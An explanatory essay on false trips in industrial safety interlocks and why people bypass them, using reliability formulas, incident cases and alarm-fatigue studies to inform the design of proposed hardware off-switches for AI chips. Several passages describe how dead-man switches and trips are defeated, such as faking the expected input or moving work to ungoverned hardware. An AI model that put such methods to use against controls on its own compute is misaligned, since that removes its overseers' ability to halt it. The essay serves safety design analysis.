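# Nuisance trips and the disabling of oversensitive safety interlocks, from railways and chemical plants to AI off-switches

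## How safety trips work and how they are defeated

A safety interlock is a device that prevents or stops an operation unless a safety condition holds. A familiar example is the switch that keeps a machine from running while its guard is open. Railways, refineries and nuclear reactors depend on more elaborate versions. Interlocks sometimes stop the work when nothing is wrong, and when that happens often, people may ignore them, switch them off or press for their removal. Researchers have proposed off-switches for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). If these switches often stopped chips for no reason, the people running the chips might disable them too.

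Whether people disable a safety device depends on how often it stops the machine wrongly, how much time or production each false stop loses, how easy the device is to defeat, and who would notice. A device that causes a false stop every week might stay in service for decades if each stop lost only a minute and workers could bypass it only by cutting a sealed cable in front of an inspector. A device that causes one false stop a year might still be disabled if that stop lost a month's output and the switch for disabling it was on the wall beside the machine.

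### Alarms, trips and demands

In a furnace that burns natural gas, the flame can go out if the gas flow drops too low, and gas that then enters the hot firebox can collect and explode. A sensor on the gas line guards against this in two stages. When the flow drops below a first limit, the sensor sets off an alarm, with a sound, a flashing light and a message calling on the operator to act. If the flow keeps falling, a protective system automatically closes the gas valves, a shutdown known as a trip. Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, describes this as the typical arrangement in the process industries, where the alarm gives the operator a chance to fix the problem before a trip stops production.

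An interlock then keeps the burner from relighting until the gas pressure has returned and fresh air has flushed the firebox. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a trip responds once conditions have left the safe range, while an interlock blocks an action that could start the trouble. Many engineers use the terms more loosely and also call the device that cuts off the gas an interlock. Doran (1994), in *Fuel Firing Apparatus*, adds that a low-gas-pressure switch must lock the burner out until somebody resets it by hand, so that the operator goes and checks the gas, which means that even a minor trip takes up someone's time.

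A demand is a real dangerous condition to which the protective system must respond, and the system's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not respond. HSE puts this probability at about one in ten for a human operator answering an alarm, and at one in a hundred at best, which is a good reason to back up alarms with automatic trips.

A false trip, which engineers also call a nuisance or spurious trip, is a trip that occurs when there is no danger. It can happen because a part has failed or because someone has set the limit too close to normal running. Harmless conditions can also trip equipment that is working correctly. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of a fire detector set off by reflected sunlight or by a welder's flame, which is a real flame but not an emergency.

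*Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), notes that a safeguard should typically face a real demand less than once a year. If a safeguard faces one real demand every five years and trips falsely twice a year, ten out of every eleven trips the people on shift see are false, even if it never misses a real danger.

### Why protective systems fail towards stopping

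A designer can use current to hold a furnace's gas valve open against a spring, so that a break in the control wire shuts off the gas. If the designer instead uses a pulse of current to close the valve, a break has no visible effect, and nobody discovers it until the gas fails and the valve stays open.

Most designers choose a spring that shuts the valve when power is lost. LANL, the Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines this fail-safe property as reaching a safe state, and staying there, when a component loses the energy that activates it. False trips are a side effect, as Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen (2016) point out in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*. If a wire breaks, the valve snaps shut, "annoying the boss, but not risking any lives", as EIT, a training college for engineers, puts it. According to EIT, designers accept false trips until the resulting hazards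 or losses exceed the gain in safety. Then they turn to voting, which means adding sensors and requiring a set number of them to agree before a trip.

In *Energise to trip*, Foord and Howard describe the two wirings as a traditional choice between safety and availability, which means having the plant running when its owner wants it. They report that about 90 percent of failures in relays, the electrically operated switches in many trip circuits, leave the circuit open. These failures push the plant towards a false trip if an open circuit means "stop", but leave it running without that protection if a trip needs current to flow. Foord and Howard think the current-to-trip arrangement can work, but they see more ways of getting it wrong.

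False trips can themselves be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand list effects such as lost production, strain on equipment, the added hazard of restarting, and a loss of confidence in the system. The industry's reference works classify false trips differently. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classes them as safe failures, while OREDA, a reliability database for the offshore oil industry, classes them as critical because of the lost production.

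### Five ways round a safeguard

To defeat a safeguard is to stop it from working, with or without authorisation. Brazier (2017) writes in *Interlocking isolation valves* that "all interlocks can be defeated", and attributes most such violations to the job or the organisation, which makes people feel that they have to defeat the interlock to get the work done.

The mildest form is reflexive cancellation, in which an operator acknowledges a warning by habit without taking in what it means. Industry guidance that Foord cites sets a long-term target of less than one alarm every five minutes for each operator. Many plants miss this target, and their operators press "acknowledge all" or go further and put a sock in the horn. Reflexive cancellation leaves the alarm working, so an inspection of the equipment would find nothing wrong.

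Plants routinely authorise temporary bypasses, because technicians have to test sensors and some equipment cannot start with every trip active. Bypassing a trip, inhibiting an alarm and isolating railway equipment all mean switching the safeguard out of service. HSE expects sites to authorise, record, monitor and review their overrides. In *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, CCPS, a safety centre for the chemical industry, asks anyone planning a bypass to confirm first what the device is for. Even so, a temporary bypass can stay in place after it is no longer needed. Foord describes a liquefied natural gas plant where someone had tested a low-temperature trip and left it in the test position. Staff found liquid at −160 °C in an ordinary steel pipe just in time to prevent a release.

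False trips can also make bypassing routine. Rodriguez, Abdul Wahab Ali and colleagues, engineers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, describe how this happens with furnaces. Unreliable flame detectors cause false trips during start-up, and one trip can shut down several other units. Operators feel forced to bypass the trips, and with repetition this becomes a habit. The engineers are drawing on experience and give no counts. To reduce false trips, they suggest, for instance, waiting four seconds instead of one before treating a missing flame as real, and shutting the furnace down only when half the flames are out.

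Permanent disabling removes a safeguard with no plan to restore it. In 1999 a vessel burst at an alumina plant and the blast injured 29 people. AIChE reports that the high-pressure interlock was bypassed and that the site had disabled pressure relief valves because they leaked after earlier openings. The plant habitually bypassed or disabled safeguards to keep production going. Its slurry tended to solidify whenever it stopped moving, so the plant wanted to avoid justified stops as well as false ones.

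In avoidance, the owner leaves the safeguard intact and moves the work to equipment that lacks it, which breaks no seal and often no rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that over-specified rules for controls on AI hardware risk false positives and compliance costs that push users towards ungoverned alternatives. This is a forecast, because hardly any such controls exist yet.

Owners can also press for repeal of the law or regulation that requires the device. Repeal is public, and it can lift the requirement for every machine at once, including those whose owners had no complaint.

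### A real demand mistaken for a false trip

On 21 August 2017 a furnace caught fire at the Esso refinery in Rotterdam. The furnace heated a liquid flowing through tubes, and the liquid kept the tubes from overheating by carrying heat away, as the Dutch public prosecution service explains in *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2023). If the liquid stopped flowing, a low-flow trip cut off the burners.

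According to Human Factors Engineering's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics*, an electrical fault at 7:30 p.m. began a chain of events that tripped all six furnaces in the unit, and the shift decided to restart them to avoid a complete shutdown. The pump feeding one furnace then cut out, at 8:25 according to the same source and at 8:05 according to Marsh (2022), in *Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire*. The operator at the control panel did not know that the spare pump was under maintenance. Flow stopped, and the trip shut the furnace down as it should.

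The crew assumed the flow meters were faulty. At 8:29 they overrode the trip by hand at a local panel and relit the burners. Just under an hour later the furnace was on fire. A tube had overheated and split, and about 109 tonnes of flammable liquid escaped. The fire injured nobody, but the unit stood idle for about a year. During the restart, the control room received about 250 alarms every ten minutes. The guidance Foord cites calls for fewer than ten in the ten minutes after a major upset.

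The company had recognised the danger of this bypass several years earlier. According to AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), it had programmed its safety system to cancel the bypass after five minutes of low flow but left the old manual switches in place. Operators thought five minutes was too short and routinely used the manual switches without following the company's bypass procedure. After the fire, the refinery's technical staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes was enough. The refinery then changed its untimed switches to require a supervisor's key.

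Stopping would have meant losing a whole unit's output, the override was within easy reach, and the people best placed to notice its use were the crew who wanted the restart. Nobody has established how often the trip had been false. Human Factors Engineering asks whether the same alarm had gone off wrongly in the preceding weeks, and criticizes the public investigations for not examining why the team distrusted it. The fire shows that operators can mistake a real demand for a false trip, but we don't know whether earlier false trips led this crew to do so.

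Brazier describes a similar misreading at a Formosa Plastics plant in 2004. An operator could not open a drain valve on a reactor, thought the control sequence was at fault, and used an air hose to force the interlocked valve open. The interlock had worked correctly, but the operator had gone to the wrong reactor. The explosion that followed killed five workers.

### Kill signals and dead-man switches

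A remote off-switch depends on messages, which it can use in two opposite ways. A kill signal is a command that must reach the device to stop it. A dead-man switch stops the device when an expected sign of approval or attention fails to arrive, as when a train driver releases a pedal that must be kept pressed down.

If the network between a control centre and a machine fails for an hour, a machine that relies on a kill signal keeps running, and anyone who needs to stop it during that hour can't. A machine with a dead-man switch stops, whether or not anyone wanted it to. This is the same choice as with the furnace wire. A dead-man switch turns every communication fault into a possible false trip or, in an AI off-switch, a possible false halt. The designer can reduce this risk by making each approval last longer than most outages. An approval good for a day would keep the machine running through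 the hour's failure, but it would also let the machine run for up to a day after someone decided to withhold the next approval.

Unplugging a cable may be enough to block a kill signal. A dead-man switch lets a machine run only while it receives an input, so anyone who wants to defeat it has to fake that input. Some boaters, for example, have a safety cord that should stop the engine if they fall overboard, but for convenience they tie it to the boat instead of to themselves.

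*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a dead-man switch that would stop an AI chip unless the chip kept receiving operating licences, which are time-limited cryptographic permissions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that on-chip controls of this kind still lack working prototypes. Direct evidence on such devices is therefore thin, and we have to rely on experience with other machines.

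### The kinds of evidence

That experience comes in six kinds, each with its own weakness:

- Reliability theory predicts how often a given design will trip falsely, but not what people will do about it.
- Experiments can change the share of false alarms while holding everything else still, though the participants are usually doing a simulated task with little at stake.
- Surveys and inspections count safeguards that are out of service. People may conceal what they have done, and the reasons they give come after the fact.
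- Accident reports describe a defeat in detail, but only where it ended badly, and as at Rotterdam the investigators may not ask why the crew distrusted the trip.
- Operating records cover whole industries over many years; they capture trips far better than motives or unauthorised bypasses.
- The behaviour of owners who unlock their own equipment shows what people do when their own money is at stake, but many of them were removing a commercial restriction and not a safeguard that tripped falsely.

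## What reliability theory says about false trips

Before anyone builds a protective system, reliability engineers estimate how often it will miss a real danger and how often it will trip falsely. Their simplest calculations need four numbers:

- The dangerous undetected failure rate, D, is how many times a year a sensor fails in a way that would keep it from reporting danger, with nothing to show that it has failed.
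- The safe failure rate, S, is how many times a year a sensor fails by reporting a danger that isn't there.
- The test interval, T, is the time between the checks that would uncover a hidden failure.
- The repair time, R, is how long a sensor stays out of order once someone knows that it has failed.

A gas-pressure sensor stuck at a normal reading has failed dangerously, and it may stay stuck for months, until the next test or until the pressure drops. If a wire to the same sensor breaks, the system registers low pressure at once, and a technician can mend the wire the next day. Dangerous failures therefore tend to last much longer than safe ones, which matters a great deal when a designer combines sensors.

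### From one sensor to three

Suppose that a sensor has 0.02 dangerous undetected failures and 0.1 safe failures a year, that technicians test it once a year, and that a repair takes one day. These are round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

In any year the sensor has a 2 percent chance of failing dangerously. A dangerous failure happens on average halfway through the year and lasts for the remaining six months, so the sensor is out of action 1 percent of the time. Its probability of failure on demand is therefore 0.01, or DT/2. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that this probability is also the average fraction of time for which the protection is down. The false trip rate is S, or one false trip every ten years.

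A designer who adds a second sensor has to decide whether one sensor's report of danger is enough to stop the plant. Under one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can stop it, so the system misses a danger only if both have failed. The chance that both have failed by time t after the last test is about (Dt)², which averages (DT)²/3, or about 0.00013, over the whole interval. But either sensor can now also stop the plant wrongly, so the false trip rate doubles to 0.2 a year.

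Under two-out-of-two voting, the system trips only if both sensors report danger. One dangerous failure is enough to leave the plant unprotected, so the probability of failure on demand doubles to 0.02. False trips are very rare, because the second sensor would have to fail safe during the day it takes to repair the first. One of the two sensors fails safe at a rate of 2S, and the chance that the other follows within the repair time is S × R. The false trip rate is therefore 2S²R, or one false trip in about 18,000 years.

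Two-out-of-three voting needs a third sensor. The system misses a danger if any two of the three have failed. There are three such pairs, so the probability is three times (DT)²/3, or 0.0004. A false trip occurs when any one of the three sensors fails safe and then either of the other two does the same, which gives a rate of 6S²R, or about 0.00016 a year.

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | In the example | False trip rate | In the example, per year |
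|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | DT/2 | 0.01 | S | 0.1 |
| One-out-of-two | (DT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2S | 0.2 |
| Two-out-of-two | DT | 0.02 | 2S²R | 0.00005 |
| Two-out-of-three | (DT)² | 0.0004 | 6S²R | 0.00016 |

These approximations hold when failures are rare and the sensors are identical and fail independently. The formulas in IEC 61508 look more complicated because they also cover failures that the system detects itself. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists them, and Lundteigen and Rausand show how to derive them in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. For one-out-of-two voting, the standard multiplies 2D² by two average down times, about half the test interval for a single sensor and about a third of it for the pair, which again gives (DT)²/3. Including the day of repair would change the failure probabilities in the example by less than 2 percent. The trade magazine PTQ (2024)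 prints the same four failure probabilities in its own example and warns readers not to use such simple formulas for real calculations.

With the same number of sensors, a designer can only trade missed dangers for false trips. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, illustrates this with two shutdown valves in series on a pipeline. The pair is safer than one valve because either can stop the flow in an emergency, but it also stops the flow wrongly twice as often because either can close by mistake. Two-out-of-three voting avoids this trade-off by adding a third sensor, which lets the system tolerate one failure of either kind. In the example, it misses 25 times fewer dangers than a single sensor and trips falsely about 600 times less often.

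Engineers pay much less attention to false trips than to missed dangers. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries, requires designers to state the highest false trip rate they will allow, but Ye points out that neither standard gives a formula for calculating that rate. An American technical report does give formulas, but Ye says the one for two-out-of-four voting is wrong. Saudi Aramco took its own formulas from that report.

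### What the low false trip rate depends on

The estimate of one false trip in 6,000 years is too optimistic. It depends first on somebody noticing when a single sensor reports a danger that the other two don't. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish between false operation of a component, a false trip of the system and a false shutdown of the plant. The three sensors in the example still produce a total of 0.3 false reports a year. With voting, a single false report leads to a repair instead of a trip, provided someone does the repair. If nobody looked at the sensors until the yearly test, a faulty one would go unrepaired for half a year on average, giving a second more time to fail, and the false trip rate would rise from 0.00016 to about 0.03 a year.

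Voting also does little to prevent false trips caused by harmless conditions that look dangerous. Reflected sunlight that sets off one flame detector may well set off the one beside it. Lundteigen and Rausand treat such false demands as a separate source of false trips and add their rate to the rate from failed parts, whatever the voting arrangement. A limit set too close to normal running causes the same problem, because three accurate sensors will all detect that the plant has crossed it.

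Besides sensors, a trip needs a logic unit, which counts the votes, and usually a valve. The failure probabilities of all three parts add up. Better voting among the sensors doesn't make the valve any less likely to rust open.

### When sensors fail together

The formulas so far treat the sensors as independent, but three sensors made in the same factory and installed in the same cold, damp corner of a plant may all fail for the same reason. A technician who misunderstands the calibration procedure will probably miscalibrate all three. Engineers call these common-cause failures and usually describe them with a single number, β, the fraction of a component's failures that also affect the other components like it.

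The usual method is to add an imaginary component that fails at β times the normal rate and disables all the sensors when it fails. For two-out-of-three voting, the probability of failure on demand becomes ((1 − β)DT)² + βDT/2. The second term, which represents common causes, soon dominates. In a textbook example, Lundteigen and Rausand find that it accounts for about 87 percent of the total when β is 10 percent.

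Designers used to base β on expert judgement and nuclear industry experience because they lacked records from oil and gas. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and classified the failures with help from operating staff. They suggest a β of 15 percent for instruments that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, compared with 6 percent in the industry's data handbook, and 12 percent for shutdown valves, compared with 5 percent. These are rough averages, because the installations differed widely and some had no common-cause failures in some equipment groups.

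With a β of 15 percent, the example looks like this:

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand, independent | With common causes | False trips a year, independent | With common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00013 | 0.0016 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0004 | 0.0018 | 0.00016 | 0.015 |

The third sensor is still worth having, but the system now misses a fifth or a sixth as many dangers as a single sensor would, rather than only a twenty-fifth. False trips happen about once every 66 years. The figures for false trips are less certain than the others, because Hauge and colleagues counted only dangerous failures, and safe failures may have other causes. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a valve with a jammed actuator, which can't close when it should but won't close by mistake either.

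A large plant also has many trips. If it has 50 single-sensor trips, each with one false trip every ten years, its operators deal with five false trips a year.

### Adding bypasses to the calculation

All these figures assume that the protective system is switched on. If operators bypass it for a fraction b of the time, it fails during that time with certainty, and the rest of the time it fails with the probability that the designer calculated. The overall probability of failure on demand is then

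b + (1 − b) × the designed value.

If b is 5 percent, or about 18 days a year, this comes to 0.060 for the single sensor, 0.050 for one-out-of-two and 0.050 for two-out-of-three. Before bypass was included, the designs' failure probabilities differed by a factor of up to 75, and now they differ by a factor of at most about 1.2. Even three and a half hours of bypass a year are enough to double the failure probability of the two-out-of-three system, if its sensors are independent.

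Reliability engineers already make a similar calculation for repairs. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a one-out-of-two system in which a repair takes a month. Technicians disconnect both sensors while they repair the faulty one, and the plant keeps running. Hidden failures contribute 0.0000256 to the probability of failure on demand, and the repairs contribute 0.00146, which is 57 times as much. Disconnecting only the faulty sensor would add far less, and stopping the plant for the repair would add nothing. These technicians have permission to disconnect the sensors, but the calculation is the same for an operator who disconnects them after losing patience with the trip.

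The bypass formula is an illustration, and its assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The most important is that danger is no more likely during a bypass than at other times. At Rotterdam the crew overrode the low-flow trip during a troubled restart, when a loss of flow was much more likely than in normal operation. If danger is five times as likely during a bypass, a system that is out of service 5 percent of the time misses about 21 percent of real dangers. On the other hand, operators might bypass a trip only when little can go wrong, or watch the instruments more closely while it is off. If an operator standing in for the trip misses one danger in ten, the figure HSE gives for responses to alarms, the two-out-of-three system would miss about 0.5 percent of dangers overall, which is still 13 times the designed value.

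### Why the most sensitive setting may not be the safest

So far b has been a fixed number. If false trips lead people to bypass the system, b depends on the false trip rate, and a more sensitive system may protect the plant less.

In theory, one-out-of-two voting misses fewer dangers than two-out-of-three voting. But it also trips falsely about once in five years, and after each false trip the crew might bypass the interlock while they wait for a technician or because they decide the sensor can't be trusted. With independent sensors, one-out-of-two loses its advantage once the average bypass after a false trip exceeds about 12 hours. With a β of 15 percent, the threshold is about nine hours.

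The same thing can happen when an engineer moves a trip's limit closer to normal operating conditions. Suppose each step towards a more sensitive setting halves the share of dangers the system misses while it is on and doubles the number of false trips. The last three columns below show the share of dangers missed overall if each false trip leads to an hour, a day or a week of bypass.

| False trips a year | Missed while switched on | An hour of bypass each | A day of bypass each | A week of bypass each |
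|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% | **3.9%** |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.0% | **1.5%** | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.55% | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 0.25% | 0.34% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| 16 | 0.125% | **0.31%** | 4.5% | 30.8% |

The safest setting in each column is in bold. If operators restore the trip within an hour, the most sensitive of the five settings is safest. If they take a day, the setting that gives two false trips a year is safest, and if they take a week, the least sensitive is. A more sensitive setting helps only if the additional dangers it catches outnumber those that get through during the extra bypasses.

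These numbers and the straight-line relation between false trips and bypass are invented. Real crews might put up with three false trips and then tie the switch down permanently after the fourth. A bypassed system also can't trip falsely, and including that in the table would slightly lower the largest figures.

### What makes a bypass worth it

To predict b, one would have to know why people bypass a system at all. A simple account compares what they gain with what they risk. Over a year, defeating a device pays if

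false trips avoided × cost of each > effort of defeating it + chance of being caught × penalty + perceived danger.

Suppose a trip goes off falsely twice a year and each stop costs $100,000. Defeating the trip saves $200,000 a year. If the penalty is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 5 percent a year, the expected penalty is $50,000 a year, so the owner gains by defeating it unless he values the added danger at more than $150,000 a year. An inspector could remove this incentive by raising the chance of being caught to 25 percent, which would raise the expected penalty to $250,000. An engineer could also remove it by cutting false trips to one every five years, which would reduce the saving to $20,000 a year.

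The gains and the risks often fall on different people. When the plant stops, the company loses $100,000 and a control-room operator has to spend the night restarting it. The company would pay most of the fine, but the operator might be standing next to the furnace. People also tend to count justified trips against the interlock, either because they mistake them for false ones or because they want to keep running anyway, as at the alumina plant where people feared the slurry would set.

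In *Theory of Safety-Related Violations of System Barriers* (2002), Polet, Vanderhaegen and Wieringa present a model that weighs the immediate benefit of crossing a safety barrier against the immediate drawbacks, such as extra work, and the "possible deficit", the harm that may follow. They conclude that designers should make crossing a barrier less rewarding and more laborious, and make the danger easier to see. They report from field observations that people cross barriers such as rules and warning signs more often than barriers built into the machine, because doing so has almost no immediate drawbacks.

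Their main example is cleaning a roller on a printing press. The official procedure requires workers to wear gloves and press the emergency stop before wiping each section of the roller. Workers who skipped the gloves and wiped the roller while it turned saved 90 seconds, or 57 percent of the time. The safeguard was a nuisance even though it worked as the designer intended, with no false trips. Saving time may also be the motive in many cases where people blame false trips.

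The model is weaker as a forecast. Polet and colleagues tabulate the likelihood of a crossing for eight combinations of high and low benefit, cost and deficit, but the ratings are their own judgement. They rate a crossing as likely wherever the benefit is high and unlikely wherever it is low. In three of the four high-benefit cases, they weren't sure and assumed the worst. The table therefore can't show how far a heavy penalty or an obvious danger would deter people.

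Some of the same researchers later tried the model on people. In *Human Behaviour Analysis of Barrier Deviations Using a Benefit-Cost-Deficit Model*, Polet, Vanderhaegen and Millot (2009) let operators of a railway simulator choose which barriers to deactivate. Safety, productivity, workload and quality all influenced the choices, and the researchers conclude that such violations are predictable. The study doesn't estimate how much more bypassing to expect from one more false trip.

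### Disuse and drift

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation and defined disuse as neglecting or underusing it. They say false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers forget how rare the real danger is when they decide how many false alarms to accept. They contrast disuse with misuse, in which people rely on automation too much and fail to monitor it. Trust, workload and risk all affect whether someone uses an automatic system, but Parasuraman and Riley consider its use hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ so much.

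*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how whole organisations drift towards the limit of what is safe. Workers look for the easiest way to do a job and managers press for lower costs, and both pressures push everyday practice towards that limit. Safety campaigns push back, but only for as long as someone keeps them up. Rasmussen argues that accidents such as the Bhopal gas leak and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge came from this kind of drift under commercial pressure, not from a coincidence of independent failures.

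Rasmussen argues that a plant with several layers of protection is especially prone to drift because violating one of them has no immediate, visible effect. In the example, if a real danger arises once in five years and the trip is bypassed 5 percent of the time, a danger will coincide with a bypass about once in a century. Everyone on the shift could bypass the trip for an entire career and never see any harm from it, while each false trip immediately loses them an evening's work, so they would conclude from experience that the bypass is harmless.

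Drift also weakens the assumption that layers of protection fail independently. The same pressure to keep the plant running can lead an operator to bypass the trip, a technician to postpone the test and a manager to put off replacing the relief valve, and each may be unaware of what the others have done. The pressure is in effect another common cause of failure, and a β estimated from sensor and valve faults won't fully account for it.

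Rasmussen's account explains why b might creep upwards over the years even if the false trip rate stays the same, but neither it nor Parasuraman and Riley's remarks on disuse contain any numbers. Reliability theory can predict that a given trip will go off falsely twice a year, and the incentive model can predict the direction in which people's behaviour will tend to change. Neither predicts how steeply b rises with the false trip rate, or whether it rises at all in a plant where a bypass needs a supervisor's key. Someone has to observe what people do to find out whether a false trip leads to an hour of bypass or a week of it.

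## What experiments show about alarms that are often false

Every alarm has a threshold, a reading above which it sounds, but dangerous and harmless conditions can produce the same readings. Burning toast may send more smoke into a detector than a sofa that has just begun to smoulder, so lowering the threshold to detect more smouldering sofas also makes the alarm sound more often for toast. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, distinguishes the quality of a detector from the setting of its threshold. A better detector reduces both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

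The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose a danger is present in one check out of 1,000, and a detector catches 99 percent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 dangers, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms in the 99,900 harmless checks, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9 percent, are real.

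This detector is excellent by most standards, yet ten out of eleven of its alarms will be false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that the share of warnings that are real is often low, even when a detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

### How people respond in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect of false alarms in experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them with another. They were less afraid the second time, and Breznitz concluded that each cancelled threat makes the next less credible. He mostly measured fear, though, and people can act on a warning without being frightened by it.

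In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90 percent of their subjects answered roughly the proportion of alarms that they expected to be real. If they expected a quarter of the alarms to be real, they answered about a quarter. Psychologists call this probability matching. The remaining 10 percent or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

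Matching is a poor strategy when all the alarms sound the same. Let c be the burden of answering an alarm, L the harm from ignoring a real one, and p the share of alarms that are real. An alarm is worth answering when p × L is greater than c. These values are the same for every alarm, so a person should answer all of them or none. With the detector above, every alarm is worth answering if the harm from a missed danger is more than about 11 times the burden of a response. Someone who matched would answer 9 percent of the alarms and so ignore 91 percent of the dangers that the detector had caught.

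The table below shows the expected effect of matching at four settings of that detector, again over 100,000 checks with 100 dangers. It uses the textbook assumption that dangerous and harmless readings follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Dangers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Dangers acted on by someone who matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 | 5,900 | 1.7% | 2 |
| 99 | 999 | 9% | 9 |
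| 94 | 100 | 48% | 46 |
| 82 | 10 | 89% | 74 |

The least sensitive setting misses 18 dangers out of 100, yet a person who matched their response rate to the share of alarms that are true would deal with about eight times as many dangers at that setting as at the one that misses only one. The extra sensitivity leads to fewer dangers being dealt with, much as it does when crews bypass a trip after each false stop. The calculation assumes, however, that people have only the alarm to go on and never check whether it is right.

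False alarms also make people slower. Getty and colleagues varied the share of warnings that were real, and people took longer to respond when few were.

People also use an alarm's silence, because it lets them get on with something else. Researchers call this reliance, and they call acting on the alarm when it sounds compliance. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms damage only compliance and missed dangers damage only reliance. They had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a second system. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms affected both and harmed overall performance more. A possible reason is that people notice every false alarm but may never find out about a miss.

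In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a task that resembled flying and an alert for conflicts with other aircraft. When the alert was more prone to false alarms, the students complied with it less and did better on the flying task. Ignoring the alert thus had an immediate benefit, of the kind that Polet and colleagues expect to lead people to cross a safety barrier.

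### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers have a similar alert on their radar, which warns them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) note in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that some people have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for aircraft collisions. If the laboratory results carried over to this job, controllers who got many false alerts would ignore some real ones or respond to them late.

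In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the same researchers looked for this in the radar records of 497 alerts at five control facilities. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. They found that 47 percent of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts didn't ignore true ones or respond to them late more often, and aircraft there didn't come too close more often. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert sounded.

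This is good evidence against a simple cry-wolf rule because it comes from trained people doing their real job. If controllers had matched their responses to the alert's reliability, they would have ignored about half of the true alerts. The most likely explanation is that they were already watching the aircraft, so they could judge each alert themselves and didn't depend on it to find conflicts. An operator whose only evidence of danger is the alarm can't do this. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

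The alerts in that study were fairly reliable for air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimate that 62 percent of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were nuisances, as were 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on which alerts controllers responded to, so a real alert that a controller ignored may have been counted as a nuisance. Experts who reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period in West African upper airspace judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). That is about one false alert a day, but two real alerts were too few to tell from the controllers' responses whether they had stopped paying attention to the alerts.

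### Why people turn alarms off

All these studies measure whether people respond to an alarm. An automatic trip takes effect without a response, so a crew that no longer trusts it can't ignore it and has to disable it. For interlocks, it would be more useful to know when people go from ignoring a device to disabling it.

Robert Sorkin, a psychologist who worked on signal detection, published a short article in 1988 called *Why Are People Turning Off Our Alarms?* One case he discussed was a 1987 train collision in Maryland, in which a locomotive crew had silenced a warning device with tape. Sorkin put much of the blame on designers. They set thresholds low to avoid missing any danger, which produces many false alarms when danger is rare, and they make the sound so loud and unpleasant that people want to stop it at once. Switching off such an alarm is a fairly sensible response to a bad design.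 Sorkin and two colleagues also proposed alarms that indicate how likely the danger is, so that a doubtful reading produces a mild signal instead of the full alarm.

Sorkin argued from accidents and theory. Finding out whether false alarms cause people to disable a device requires giving similar people devices with different false alarm rates and checking later how many still work. Researchers have done this several times with smoke alarms.

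### Two kinds of smoke alarm

Most household smoke alarms are either ionisation alarms, in which smoke disturbs a small electric current between two electrodes, or photoelectric alarms, in which smoke scatters a beam of light into a sensor. Ionisation alarms respond faster to flaming fires and photoelectric alarms to smouldering ones. Ionisation alarms also tend to give more false alarms, because they detect the small particles from ordinary cooking.

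*Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000) compared the two types of alarm in four Inupiat villages north of the Arctic Circle. Two villages received ionisation alarms (65 homes) and two received photoelectric alarms (58 homes). Six months later the researchers surveyed the 104 households they could reach. Homes with ionisation alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms, and 11 of their alarms (19 percent) were disconnected, compared with two (4 percent) of the photoelectric ones. The villages were alike in income, household size and floor area, but each received only one type of alarm and the types were not assigned at random, so some other difference between the villages could have contributed.

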